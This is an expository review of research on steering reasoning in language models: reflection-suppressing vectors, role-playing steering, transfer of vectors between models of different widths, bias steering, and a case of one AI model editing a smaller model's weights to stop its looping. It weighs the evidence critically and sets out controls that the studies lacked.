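Most work on checking and backtracking tries to reduce them, because reasoning models often repeat the same reasoning. An earlier method called SEAL looks for paragraphs containing words such as "wait" or "verify". It averages the activations where those paragraphs start, subtracts the average for ordinary paragraphs, and steers the model away from the resulting direction.

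*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* started from the suspicion that many of these paragraphs were accidents. The study took 541 of them from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's solutions to 100 MATH training problems, cut the text just before each one, and had the model continue ten times. In 54% of cases, the behaviour appeared in none of the continuations. The study built its vector from the 36 paragraphs where the behaviour returned at least eight times out of ten. It also removed the four directions along which the questions varied most, so that the vector would carry less of the subject matter.

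Steering away from this vector at paragraph breaks raised the model's MATH-500 score from 60.8% to 78.4%. The average answer length fell from 1,547 words to 1,008, and the number of reflection words fell from 39.1 to 10.7. SEAL reached 73.4%, and prompting the model to reflect less reached 67.2%.

These scores are for answers limited to 4,096 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the model scored 18.2% without steering and 50.4% with it. Raising the limit to 4,096 without steering added 42.6 points, more than steering added at either limit. Much of steering's benefit therefore probably comes from helping the model finish its answers within the limit, but the paper doesn't report how many answers finished.

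The choice of paragraphs affected accuracy. With the shorter limit, the vector from the reliable paragraphs alone reached 49.6%, while vectors from five random selections of the same number of paragraphs averaged 42.5%, about the same as SEAL. The researchers chose the cut-off of eight in ten using MATH-500 itself, so this advantage may be slightly inflated. Adding SEAL's vector instead of subtracting it lowered accuracy from 18.2% to 12.6% at a coefficient of 20, and to 7.0% at 50. The comparison doesn't include random directions.

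*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) found that the same kind of steering had a drawback when the model had more room. The method uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description.

Vitenko found 35 places in a single Qwen3-1.7B chain of thought where the model was about to express doubt. One model described the activation at each place, including what was likely to come next, and Vitenko replaced that prediction with one in which the solution continues. Another model rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and the average difference between the two sets of activations became the steering vector. VERS adds this vector at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, scaled to the magnitude of the current activation.

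| Test | Unsteered accuracy | Change with VERS | Tokens saved by VERS | Change with a prompt to be concise | Tokens saved by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.3% | −0.8 points | 45.8% | −0.1 points | 34.9% |
| MATH-500 | 91.2% | −3.1 points | 31.3% | −1.8 points | 23.9% |
| 128 competition problems | 50.0% | −7.0 points | 14.1% | not tested | not tested |

VERS saves more tokens than the prompt but also lowers accuracy more. Random vectors of the same length didn't shorten the answers, so the direction matters here too. On MATH-500, the accuracy loss grew with difficulty, from nothing at level 1 to 8.2 points at level 5. Three larger Qwen3 models, steered with adapted versions of the vector, still lost 3.2 to 5.6 points on the competition problems.

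Steering may do more harm on harder problems because more of the model's checks are necessary there. At one of the 35 places, the model had just calculated an area of 624 for a shape whose area the problem gave as 288. The model was right to doubt its result, but the edit replaced that doubt with an ordinary next step. A vector averaged over such cases makes the model skip useful doubts as well as useless ones.

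Vitenko tried to separate the two. A classifier ranked moments before a useful check above other paragraph breaks about 84% of the time, but neither of two attempts at selective steering improved the balance between accuracy and length.

### When another check helps

Reflection seems to help in Countdown and hurt on MATH-500, but the studies differ in model, task and length limit. Let A be the chance that a model's current answer is right, c the chance that a check repairs a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. One more check changes accuracy by

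(1 − A)c − Ab

Vitenko's data give rough values of A and b for Qwen3-1.7B. Across 1,000 chains of thought, the model's current answer was already right in 42.6% of the cases where it expressed doubt (A = 0.426), and the check left 97% of those right answers unchanged (b = 0.03). At these values, a check needs to repair only 2.2% of wrong answers to fix as many answers as it spoils.

In a related experiment, Vitenko stopped the model once it had given the same answer four times in a row and returned that answer. Accuracy was 13.7 points lower than when the model continued, so later reasoning evidently corrects many answers.

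By this reasoning, checks are usually worth making, but they do harm when they use up tokens the model needs to finish its solution. This fits the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose gain from suppressing reflection fell from 32.2 points to 17.6 when the token limit rose from 1,024 to 4,096. A still higher limit might remove or even reverse the gain.

Countdown is at the other extreme, because checking an answer is easy and reliable. The model only has to compare its result with the target, and if the result is wrong, it can try another combination. On such a task, more reflection should therefore help a model that gives up early, but one that already checks everything several times may do better with less.

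The results also depend on how strongly the model is steered. With VERS at full strength, Qwen3-1.7B switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at competition problems. When the vector was twice as long as the activation, it made the 235-billion-parameter model reach the token limit in 39% of its attempts, which Vitenko attributes to loops.

### Maths teachers and quiz contestants

People often tell a model to act as an expert, hoping for better answers. In *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025) turned such roles into vectors, much as persona vectors represent traits. The model played a mathematics teacher for arithmetic and a quiz contestant for general knowledge.

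They ran 1,000 questions through each model with and without a role prompt, using five versions of each role so that the vector would depend less on particular wording. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find which features the role prompt activated more strongly and more often. They combined the top 15 into one vector, added it only at the last token of the prompt, and scaled the resulting activation back to its original length.

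The table shows accuracy without worked examples, where the effects were generally largest. SVAMP contains short arithmetic word problems, and CSQA contains multiple-choice commonsense questions. Each cell gives the scores with the plain prompt, with the best of the five role prompts, and with steering. In all three conditions, the prompt included an instruction to think step by step.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | CSQA |
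|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3 / 38.1 / 44.7 | 59.8 / 54.6 / 63.7 | 31.9 / 27.3 / 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.4 / 24.3 / 22.1 | 31.6 / 55.1 / 34.2 | 17.2 / 25.9 / 20.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39.1 / 49.7 / 39.9 | 37.5 / 75.3 / 45.1 | 41.7 / 46.4 / 48.1 |

Steering raised every score in the table, while the role prompt lowered all three of Llama's scores. But the prompt usually worked better than steering for the Gemma models, and it led by 20 to 30 points on SVAMP. The prompt was chosen as the best of five by test score, which inflates its results, but not by enough to explain the gap on SVAMP.

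Little of this looks like expertise. CSQA has five options per question, so random guessing would score 20%, and Gemma-2-2B's 17.2% suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Four worked examples raised Gemma-2-9B's SVAMP score from 37.5% to 81.2%, and steering then added just 0.1 points, so the examples had evidently supplied most of what the role could offer.

In one of the paper's examples, DVDs cost $107 a pack, with $106 off, and the model has to work out how many packs $93 will buy. The unsteered model ignored the discount and divided 93 by 107. The steered model wrote "Math is a process", worked out that a pack now costs $1, and answered 93. The model could surely subtract 106 from 107 without the mathematics teacher vector, so the vector probably changed how it approached the problem.

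### Why style and reasoning overlap

A model generates each word from the text so far, including its own chain of thought. Writing "Wait" makes a correction more likely, and any correction becomes part of the text from which the model produces its answer. A steering vector can therefore affect the answer by changing the style of the chain of thought, even if the vector contains no mathematics.

Kim and colleagues have evidence of this from training as well as steering. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen-2.5-3B on correct solutions to the same Countdown problems, one on solutions written as conversations and the other on solutions written as monologues. They then trained both with reinforcement learning. After 40 steps, the conversational copy solved about 38% of problems and the monologue copy solved about 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the scores after 150 steps were about 40% and 18%.

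The conversations also began with descriptions of the speakers, so the two sets differed in more than dialogue. A Qwen model that had not first been trained on either kind of solution eventually caught up with the one trained on conversations, which suggests that the conversations mainly sped up learning. The model without this initial training also developed some conversational habits, though it was rewarded only for accuracy and format.

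Counting the visible signs of a habit isn't enough to predict its effect on reasoning. In one of Vitenko's tests, VERS and an ordinary difference-of-means vector each removed about 90% of the paragraphs that opened with a doubt, but VERS shortened the median chain of thought by 55% and the difference-of-means vector shortened it by 27%.

A more useful distinction is between choosing the next step and carrying it out. A steering vector that makes the model check its work affects only the choice, but it can still raise accuracy substantially. In the earlier example of eight steps that are each right 95% of the time, suppose the model also checks every step, fixes half of its mistakes and introduces no new ones. Each step becomes 97.5% reliable, and the share of fully correct solutions rises from 66% to 82%. With 20 steps, it rises from 36% to 60%.

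Both results exceed what a vector could achieve by only making a model write out its steps. They still wouldn't prove that the vector added a new skill, because the ability to find and repair the mistakes could already have been in the weights.

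## Moving a reasoning vector from one model to another

A steering vector can raise a model's accuracy while every step still relies on skills in the model's own weights. It would be more remarkable if a vector from a strong model gave a weaker model a skill it lacked. Copying a vector is easy between closely related models of the same width, meaning that their activations contain the same number of values. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, used vectors from the Llama 2 base model to steer the chat version. When the widths differ, researchers have to convert the vector first, and the conversion may add information that wasn't in the original.

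### Swapping vectors between siblings

In a mathematics test in *CoT Vectors*, Qi and colleagues took a vector from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and added it to the activations of the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They describe the result as preliminary.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues made a wider set of swaps, using vectors trained by reward at every layer. They moved the vectors among the base, Instruct and Math versions of two Qwen2.5 models, and between the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured each swap by its

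relative gain = (score with the donor's vectors − unsteered score) / (score with the recipient's own vectors − unsteered score)

A value of 1 means the borrowed vectors work as well as the recipient's own, and a negative value means they do harm.

| Recipient | Base donor | Instruct donor | Math donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | own | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Instruct | 0.94 | own | 0.31 |
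| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Math | 0.36 | 0.21 | own |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | own | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Instruct | 0.55 | own | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Math | 0.32 | 0.05 | own |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | own | 0.28 | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Instruct | 0.74 | own | none |

Thirteen of the 14 swaps helped, and the average relative gain was 0.37. Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and instruction tuning largely preserve the useful directions, which fits the 0.94 result but is a generous reading of the average. The table better supports their suggestion that reusing a base model's vectors can improve related models with little compute.

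If the vectors carried the donor's skill, vectors from a donor that is better at mathematics should sometimes help a weaker recipient more than the recipient's own do. No value in the table exceeds 1, even with a Math model as the donor, so the recipients evidently gained at least as much from their own vectors as from another model's.

Base vectors helped Instruct models more than Instruct vectors helped base models in all three families. One possible reason is that a base model has to learn how to present an answer as well as how to approach the problem. An Instruct model can already present answers, so training may add little of that skill to its vectors. The swaps also lack a random-vector control, and some of the smaller gains may come from reward training making token choices less random.

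### From a large model to a smaller one

Qi and colleagues took on the harder case, where the two models have different widths. Their method has two stages:

1. They train a vector v in the large model, the teacher, to imitate the effect of having read a worked solution, as in *CoT Vectors*. This uses all of the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K or MATH.
2. They train a matrix P that converts v into a vector z = Pv of the right width for the smaller model, the student. This uses 200 training problems and their final answers, without any worked steps. Both models' weights stay frozen.

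For a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, P converts a vector of 3,584 numbers into one of 1,536, so P itself contains about 5.5 million numbers. After training, the researchers can discard P and the teacher because the student needs only z.

They trained a separate P for each candidate layer of the student, then chose the layer and the steering strength on 200 labelled problems from the test set. They report accuracy on the remaining 1,119 GSM8K problems and 4,800 MATH problems. All the models are from the Qwen2.5-Math family.

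| Teacher | Student | Test | Student alone | With vector | Teacher alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B-Instruct | 1.5B base | GSM8K | 44.95 | 66.93 | 95.89 |
| 7B-Instruct | 1.5B base | MATH | 38.08 | 59.13 | 83.23 |
| 72B-Instruct | 7B base | GSM8K | 61.48 | 71.85 | 96.07 |
| 72B-Instruct | 7B base | MATH | 53.17 | 71.04 | 86.02 |
| 7B-Instruct | 1.5B-Instruct | GSM8K | 86.33 | 86.24 | 95.89 |
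| 7B-Instruct | 1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 76.10 | 76.44 | 83.23 |

The gains for the base students are far too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of a score on 4,800 problems is about 0.7 points. These gains close between 30% and 54% of the gap between the students' scores and the teacher's.

During training, however, the student goes straight from the question to the final answer, with the vector at full strength. In testing, it writes out its steps, with the vector at 2% to 25% of that strength. The training therefore didn't directly optimize for whatever makes the vector useful at low strength.

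The researchers also trained the 1.5B base student in other ways on the same 200 MATH problems. LoRA reached 49.0%, full fine-tuning 47.9% and a distillation method called DistiLLM 49.2%, each about ten points below the vector. This comparison favours the vector because the first stage had already used the whole training set, including its worked solutions. The vector also benefited from the search on 200 labelled test problems, and the paper describes no such search for the other methods.

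### The student that barely moved

The 1.5B-Instruct student has the same size, width and teacher as the base student, but it gained only 0.34 points on MATH. The vector corrected 183 wrong answers and made 167 correct ones wrong. If each of those 350 changes were equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about 19, so a difference of 16 is consistent with chance. On GSM8K, the vector corrected 43 answers and made 44 wrong.

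Qi and colleagues suggest that this student had less room to improve, but the teacher was still 7.1 points ahead on MATH and 9.6 points ahead on GSM8K. A vector that carried the teacher's reasoning ought to have closed some of that gap.

Elicitation explains the contrast better. Instruction tuning had already taught the Instruct student to work through a problem and finish with an answer, while the base student often failed to do so. The base student scored 26.2% on the short problems of SVAMP and 45.0% on the longer problems of GSM8K. A lack of mathematical skill would be unlikely to produce a lower score on the shorter problems. The GSM8K vector raised the base student's SVAMP score to 70.1%, and the MATH vector raised it to 62.3%. On ASDiv, another set of word problems, the same two vectors raised its score from 33.9% to 75.8% and 69.4%, respectively.

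The vector improved some of the student's answers. When asked for the cost of six erasers and eight pencils, the unsteered student wrote a line about chocolates and then repeated the word "Highlight" 502 times. With the vector, it calculated 12 + 24 = 36. In another problem, the unsteered student wrote the correct equation D + (D + 7) + 2D = 43 but jumped to D = 10. With the vector, it simplified the equation first and found D = 9. Here the vector seems to act like a constant instruction to show each step. Steering could also lead to wrong answers. In a problem about feeding chickens, the steered student found the correct total of 20 cups, but then divided by the 20 chickens and answered 1.

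One problem asked how many boxes of eight were needed to hold a total of 72 pencils. The steered student correctly answered nine, while the teacher answered ten. Qi and colleagues infer that the vector can hold a problem-solving structure that the teacher applies inconsistently. A simpler explanation is that the student could already add up the pencils and divide by eight.

A base model can benefit from fixed vectors without a larger teacher. Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train vectors in the base models themselves, and on GSM8K and MATH these sometimes did better than training all the weights. Their method adds a vector at every layer, so the results give little evidence about the quality of the teacher's vector, but they fit the view that base models already have much of the reasoning skill.

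Results on programming are more mixed. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 3.2 to 4.7 points on four coding tests, or about 23 more correct programs out of 576, so an Instruct model can benefit a little. In one case, the unsteered student called the right statistical function but used the wrong one of its two results, and adding the vector corrected this.

The base version of that student gained 9.7 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, but nothing on DS-1000, a set of data-science tasks. It had the most to learn from the teacher on DS-1000, where it solved 10.7% of the problems and the teacher solved 57.3%. Qi and colleagues say that the vector seems to work best when the student already has the basic ability to use it, which is close to a definition of elicitation.

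### What the matrix can supply

The larger problem with calling this "transfer" is that training P could produce the student's entire vector. The short algebraic argument below isn't from Qi and colleagues.

Take any nonzero teacher vector v and any student vector u. The matrix

P = uvᵀ / ‖v‖²

converts v into u exactly, because vᵀv = ‖v‖². If v = (3,4) and u = (2,−1), for example, the rows of P are (0.24, 0.32) and (−0.12, −0.16), and Pv = (2,−1). The same u is within reach from a vector of random numbers. The success of Pv therefore doesn't show that v contained anything useful.

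Training might still favour some teacher vectors over others, so it helps to follow one step of it. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to z, which shows how a small change in each number of z would change the loss. Changing the entry of P in row i and column j changes zᵢ in proportion to vⱼ, so the gradient for that entry is gᵢvⱼ. With learning rate η, one step of plain gradient descent gives

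P′ = P − ηgvᵀ

and the student's vector becomes

z′ = P′v = z − η‖v‖²g

Dropping P and training z directly with a learning rate of η‖v‖² would give exactly the same step. The step depends on the length of v but not on its direction. The same holds for every later step.

The direction of v could still affect the starting point, P₀v, where P₀ is the matrix before training. If P₀ contains independent random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, each number in P₀v also follows a bell curve, whose width depends only on the length of v. Two teacher vectors of equal length would then have the same distribution of starting points and learn in the same way. Individual runs would differ, but averaged over many random starts, the teacher's vector would do no better than a random one of the same length.

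Despite its 5.5 million numbers, the trained matrix also encodes only one learned student vector, and nothing about how the teacher's activations correspond to the student's. Every training step adds a multiple of vᵀ to each row, so the trained matrix is P = P₀ + cvᵀ, where P₀ is the random initial matrix and c is a list of 1,536 numbers. Given a different teacher vector w, it returns P₀w + c(v·w), which is random noise plus a multiple of the same c.

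Many researchers train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. The size of vⱼ then cancels out and only its sign remains. If we ignore a tiny constant that Adam uses to avoid dividing by zero, z moves as it would under direct training with the learning rate multiplied by

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

Two vectors of equal length can learn at different speeds here because their entries can have different sums. The vectors (3,4) and (5,0) both have length 5, but their entries add up to 7 and 5. A trained vector with a few very large entries would therefore behave differently from a random vector of the same length, but not because of any reasoning it contained.

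### Weighing the controls

Qi and colleagues ran two controls with the 1.5B base student on MATH and with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HumanEval. One replaced v with a random vector of the same length and trained P as before. The other dropped P and trained z directly on the final answers.

| Method | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.08 | 72.81 |
| Student vector trained directly | 37.46 | 71.93 |
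| Random vector with trained P | 42.63 | 70.18 |
| Teacher's vector with trained P | 59.13 | 77.19 |

At face value, these scores are good evidence that the teacher's vector matters. It beat the random vector by 16.5 points on MATH, which Qi and colleagues take as support for its value. Its lead on HumanEval was only eight problems out of 114, so most of the evidence comes from MATH.

But under plain gradient descent with a symmetric random start, the teacher's direction can't cause a systematic lead, so the lead must come from chance or from some departure from those conditions. The paper doesn't give the optimiser, the learning rate or the starting values of P. It mentions "fixed random seeds" but not the number of runs.

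The results could well be due to chance if each score comes from a single run. Two passes through 200 problems allow at most 400 updates, so z may end up close to where it started, and different starts could give very different results. Adam could also have given the two vectors different effective learning rates. A non-random starting matrix might preserve some of the teacher's numbers, but position 5 in a large model's activations doesn't naturally correspond to position 5 in a small model's.

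The score for direct training is equally hard to interpret. Direct training can reach any z that the matrix can produce, so its failure can't mean that the 200 answers held too little information. The learning rate is a likelier cause. If v has a length of 10, plain gradient descent through P moves z 100 times as fast as direct training at the same nominal rate. With Adam, the factor would be nearly 500 if v resembled a typical random vector. The directly trained vector may have hardly moved, which would explain why its score was within a point of the unsteered student's.

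A better control would shuffle the numbers in the teacher's vector and flip some of their signs at random. This would destroy whatever the vector represented but keep its length and the sum of its absolute values, so on average its effect on training should not differ from the original's under either plain gradient descent or Adam. The researchers would need to repeat the training from several random starts. If the shuffled vector also reached about 59%, the teacher's reasoning would have contributed nothing. If it stayed near 43%, the vector's direction would matter, and the researchers would then need to explain how it passed through P.

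Another solution is to learn P without using v. Qi and colleagues cite earlier methods that fit a map between two models' activations and then use it to move steering vectors. Such a map isn't fitted to any one vector's score, so if the converted vector works, its content is much more likely to have come from the donor.

### Visual reasoning without a trained matrix

In *VisCoT-Steer*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by converting vectors without training on the recipient's answers. They use models that read images as well as text. The donor, DeepEyes-7B, has learned to reason about the question, mark a region of the picture with a box, zoom in on it, and then answer.

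To extract the vectors, the researchers gave the donor model 1,000 image questions under three prompts. The first asked for the whole procedure, the second left out the written reasoning, and the third left out the zooming. Subtracting the second prompt's average activations from the first's gave the reasoning vector. Subtracting the third's from the first's gave the vector for grounding, which means finding the relevant part of the image. The researchers added the reasoning vector only while the recipient model was reasoning, and the grounding vector only while it was choosing a box.

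If the recipient model has a different width, the method resamples the vector's numbers as if they were samples of a sound wave, much as audio software changes a recording's sample rate. It then rescales the vector to its original magnitude.

The table gives accuracy before and after steering on V* and HR-Bench, which test fine detail in large images, and on two sets of mathematics problems with diagrams.

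| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes-7B (donor) | 88.5 | 74.0 | 66.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9 → 93.7 | 68.1 → 73.1 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 38.9 → 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.5 → 66.5 | 48.1 → 58.3 | 51.9 → 53.9 | 32.1 → 33.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4 → 92.7 | 78.1 → 79.4 | 66.0 → 66.9 | 49.7 → 50.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 69.6 → 72.3 | 36.3 → 50.4 | 58.0 → 61.5 | 35.0 → 35.7 |
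| Qwen3-VL-32B | 92.2 → 94.2 | 86.8 → 86.8 | 78.1 → 78.1 | 59.6 → 59.9 |

The gains are often large on tasks that involve finding details, but they average only about 1.4 points on each mathematics test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained the most on MathVerse. DeepEyes-7B was trained from that model, so the transfer was between related models and needed no resampling.

Three of the steered recipients also beat the donor on V*. Qwen3-VL-32B was better than the donor before steering and still improved. The donor is unlikely to have given it a skill it was already better at, so the vectors probably made it use its own skill more consistently. Steering lengthened Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average response from 99 to 162 tokens, and the reasoning vector caused nearly all of the increase. The donor's own responses averaged 836 tokens, so the recipient had not fully adopted the donor's way of working.

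It is puzzling that resampling works on activations. Neighbouring samples of a sound wave are related, but the order of the numbers in an activation is arbitrary, and reordering them consistently throughout a model would not change its output. Wang and colleagues also tried a conversion that matched the main directions of variation in the two models' activations. On Qwen3-VL-4B, it produced V* scores identical to those from resampling, both overall and for the two subtypes of question.

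The researchers interpret the identical scores from the two conversions as proof that their method doesn't depend on one way of converting vectors. But two conversions this different should usually produce different directions, so the direction may not matter much. A random vector of the same length would test this, but they don't report one. They also don't report results for vectors extracted from each recipient model with the same three prompts. If those worked as well, there would be no need for a donor model.

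Timing mattered. When the researchers applied both vectors throughout the response, Qwen3-VL-4B's V* score fell to 85.3%, slightly below the unsteered 86.4%. This shows that not every disturbance helps regardless of timing, but a random vector applied at the right moments might still help.

### A bias direction that did not carry over

Even closely related models can respond very differently to the same kind of steering. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Liu and Sreedhar tested this with cognitive biases, such as ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is. They wrote 470 questions covering 11 types of bias. Each question has a "lure", the wrong answer that the bias makes tempting.

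They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model of the same architecture. Without steering, Llama chose the lure on 33.2% of the questions and the reasoning model on 25.5%, though the reasoning model was still highly vulnerable to some types of bias. They then steered along a direction from a linear classifier that separates biased from unbiased cases before the model begins to answer.

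On the three types of bias the models were most vulnerable to, changing the coefficient from 5 to −5 raised Llama's lure rate steadily from 31% to 69%, and none of its answers became incoherent. The same procedure had almost no effect on the reasoning model. Liu and Sreedhar tried four layers, including the one where the classifier worked best, and its lure rate stayed within a range of about 5 points.

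A linear classifier could still detect the bias in the reasoning model's activations, so they still contained that information. As with the honesty and reasoning directions, detecting a property didn't guarantee that steering could control it.

One possible explanation is that Llama answers soon after the prompt, while a reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, where it can correct a wrong initial judgment. Another is that the steering may have been too weak. In a related check, it hardly changed the reasoning model's predictions while the model read the prompt, and Liu and Sreedhar accept that a calibrated or more flexible intervention might succeed. Their steering comparison covers only one pair of models, so it doesn't establish that reasoning training generally blocks steering. But it is a good reason to test a transferred vector on each new model, even one with the same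 architecture and width.

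## GPT-6 Astra's repair of a looping maths model

A strong model can also help a weaker one by editing its weights, without supplying any activations. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT described such an edit in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and raised Qwen's MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers use "weight-space programming" to mean a language model reading and changing another network's weights directly, without gradient descent.

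### How Astra found the loop

Astra could inspect and change Qwen's weights in Python. It could also run Qwen on practice problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets in up to 50 rounds, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the successful session took about 20 hours.

Qwen tended to repeat the same text until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, which 85 of its first 96 answers did. Astra traced the repetition to a direction that the feed-forward parts of layers 15 and 19 write into the residual stream, and weakened that direction by changing some of the weights in those parts.

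| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, correct | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The researchers used the same settings to generate answers before and after the repair, according to the Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026). The gains therefore didn't come from a change in Qwen's sampling method.

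The IFEval result is the best clue to what the edit did. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Qwen's score nearly tripled, although Astra had practised only on mathematics. Better algebra wouldn't help a model avoid commas, but stopping endless repetition should help with almost any task.

A modest reduction in the risk of looping at each step can greatly increase the share of answers that finish, because the risk builds up over a long answer. Suppose an answer takes 50 steps, and each step has the same chance of starting an endless loop. If that chance is 5.2%, only 7% of answers finish, but if it is 0.8%, 67% do. The 50 steps are invented, and real loops are less regular, but the calculation shows how a small local change could produce scores like these without teaching Qwen any mathematics.

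### Accuracy against finished answers

The share of MATH-500 answers that stayed within the limit rose 59.9 points, from 7% to 66.9%, while accuracy rose 40.2 points. If the edit only let answers finish, about two thirds of the newly finished answers were correct (40.2 / 59.9 = 0.67), which is believable for a model that could already solve many of the problems.

These totals can't establish that the edit left Qwen's reasoning unchanged, though. Before the edit, accuracy was slightly higher than the share of finished answers (7.9% against 7%). If both figures come from the same answers, some that hit the limit must have been graded correct, presumably because Qwen had given its result before it began to repeat itself.

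Comparing accuracy among finished answers before and after the edit would also be misleading. The few answers that Qwen finished before the edit were probably to the easiest problems, and the edit let it finish harder ones as well. Accuracy among finished answers could therefore fall from nearly 100% to at most 72% (48.1 / 66.9) without Qwen getting worse at maths.

A better test would follow individual problems. It could measure the unedited model's pass@k on the problems that the edit fixed, or cut off each looping answer at the first repetition and prompt the unedited model for a final answer.

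### The model that rarely looped

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra try to improve Gemma 3 270M, a Google model about a third the size of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Gemma started with a MATH-500 score similar to Qwen's but rarely looped. Astra's best edit raised Gemma's score from 6.8% to 7.7%, a difference of four or five problems. Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove.

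The researchers interpret the Qwen result as elicitation. They conclude that weight-space programming can remove obstacles to an ability a model already has, but can't necessarily create an ability it lacks.

Their reading is sensible, but Gemma is weak evidence for its second half. Gemma is a smaller model from another family, and it may have had little hidden ability to bring out, whether or not it looped. Astra's failure to find a useful edit also doesn't prove that none exists. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several other leading models on 42 tasks that involve reading and editing weights, and found that the models couldn't tell an impossible edit from a hard one.

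### Why the edit is a form of steering

Astra changed the model's weights instead of its activations, but changing the output weights of a feed-forward layer has the same effect as activation steering with a strength that depends on the input.

Let x be the list of activities of the feed-forward units in a layer, and let W be the matrix that turns x into an update to the residual stream. Choose a direction d in the residual stream, a "sensing" vector s with one number for each unit, and a scale a. Adding a·d·sᵀ to the weights gives

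(W + a·d·sᵀ)x = Wx + a(s·x)d

because sᵀx is a single number, the dot product s·x. The layer writes what it wrote before, plus a multiple of d. Ordinary steering adds αv with the same α at every token. Here v is d and α is a(s·x), which changes from token to token. The direction d determines what the edit adds, and s determines when and how much.

For example, with d = (2,−1), s = (0,1,0) and a = −0.5, the edit adds −2d, or (−4,2), at a token where x = (3,4,1), because s·x is 4. It adds nothing where x = (3,0,1), because s·x is zero.

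The same formula can weaken a direction that the layer itself writes. Give d a length of 1 and set s = Wᵀd. Then

s·x = d·Wx

which is the amount the layer was about to write along d. With a = −1, the edit removes all of it, and with a = −0.5 it removes half. Tokens at which the layer writes nothing along d stay as they were.

This matches the accounts of how Astra weakened the repeating direction, and suggests why an edit might work better than a fixed vector. A fixed vector strong enough to break a loop also pushes every token outside the loop. One could test whether this matters for Qwen by adding d at a constant strength and comparing the scores. If s·x hardly varies between tokens, the fixed vector should do about as well.

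The equivalence is exact, but it holds for any change to W, because every such change is a sum of terms like a·d·sᵀ. Contrastive weight steering and even full fine-tuning of W therefore count as steering in this sense. The description is informative only when one or two terms make up the change, because then someone can examine each direction to find out what it does.

Separate evidence suggests that language models tend to make edits of this kind. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, asked four leading models to edit weaker ones so they could perform a task without the examples they normally need in the prompt. In most runs, the editor measured how the examples shifted the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, then wrote that shift, which is a steering vector, into the weights.

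The sparsest of these edits used feed-forward units that responded to the prompt's format and were otherwise almost inactive. The edited models were as accurate as models prompted with the examples or fine-tuned on them, but did worse when the wording changed. A likely reason is that a sensing vector tuned to one format may give a small s·x on another, so the edit adds very little.

### Three more attempts at the same repair

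Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory report the closest replication in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*. They also had Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B with 50 rounds of running the model. Their unedited model scored 8.35% on MATH-500 and 21.4% on half of IFEval, close to the MIT figures, so Qwen's low starting scores are reproducible. They ran three separate searches for a mathematics edit.

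| Search | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 1,023 | 29.45 points |
| First rerun | 1,037,572 | 5.00 points |
| Second rerun | 1,981,083 | 27.30 points |

The main run reached 37.8%, about ten points short of the MIT result. Gains of 27 to 29 points are far too large to be noise, so the central finding is supported. But the first rerun gained only 5 points with the same editor, model and budget, so a good result evidently depends a lot on how the search happens to go.

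In the main run, Astra changed a single column of W, the one that holds what one feed-forward unit writes to the residual stream, so s in the formula is zero except at that unit. The repair amounts to steering along one direction, with a strength set by that unit's activity. Astra's original edit may have changed 128 such columns, since 131,072 is 128 × 1,024, but the count alone isn't enough to confirm this.

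The first rerun also used a single term a·d·sᵀ, spread over about a million weights, but it gave the smallest gain. A steering-like edit therefore isn't enough unless the direction and the sensing vector both suit the problem.

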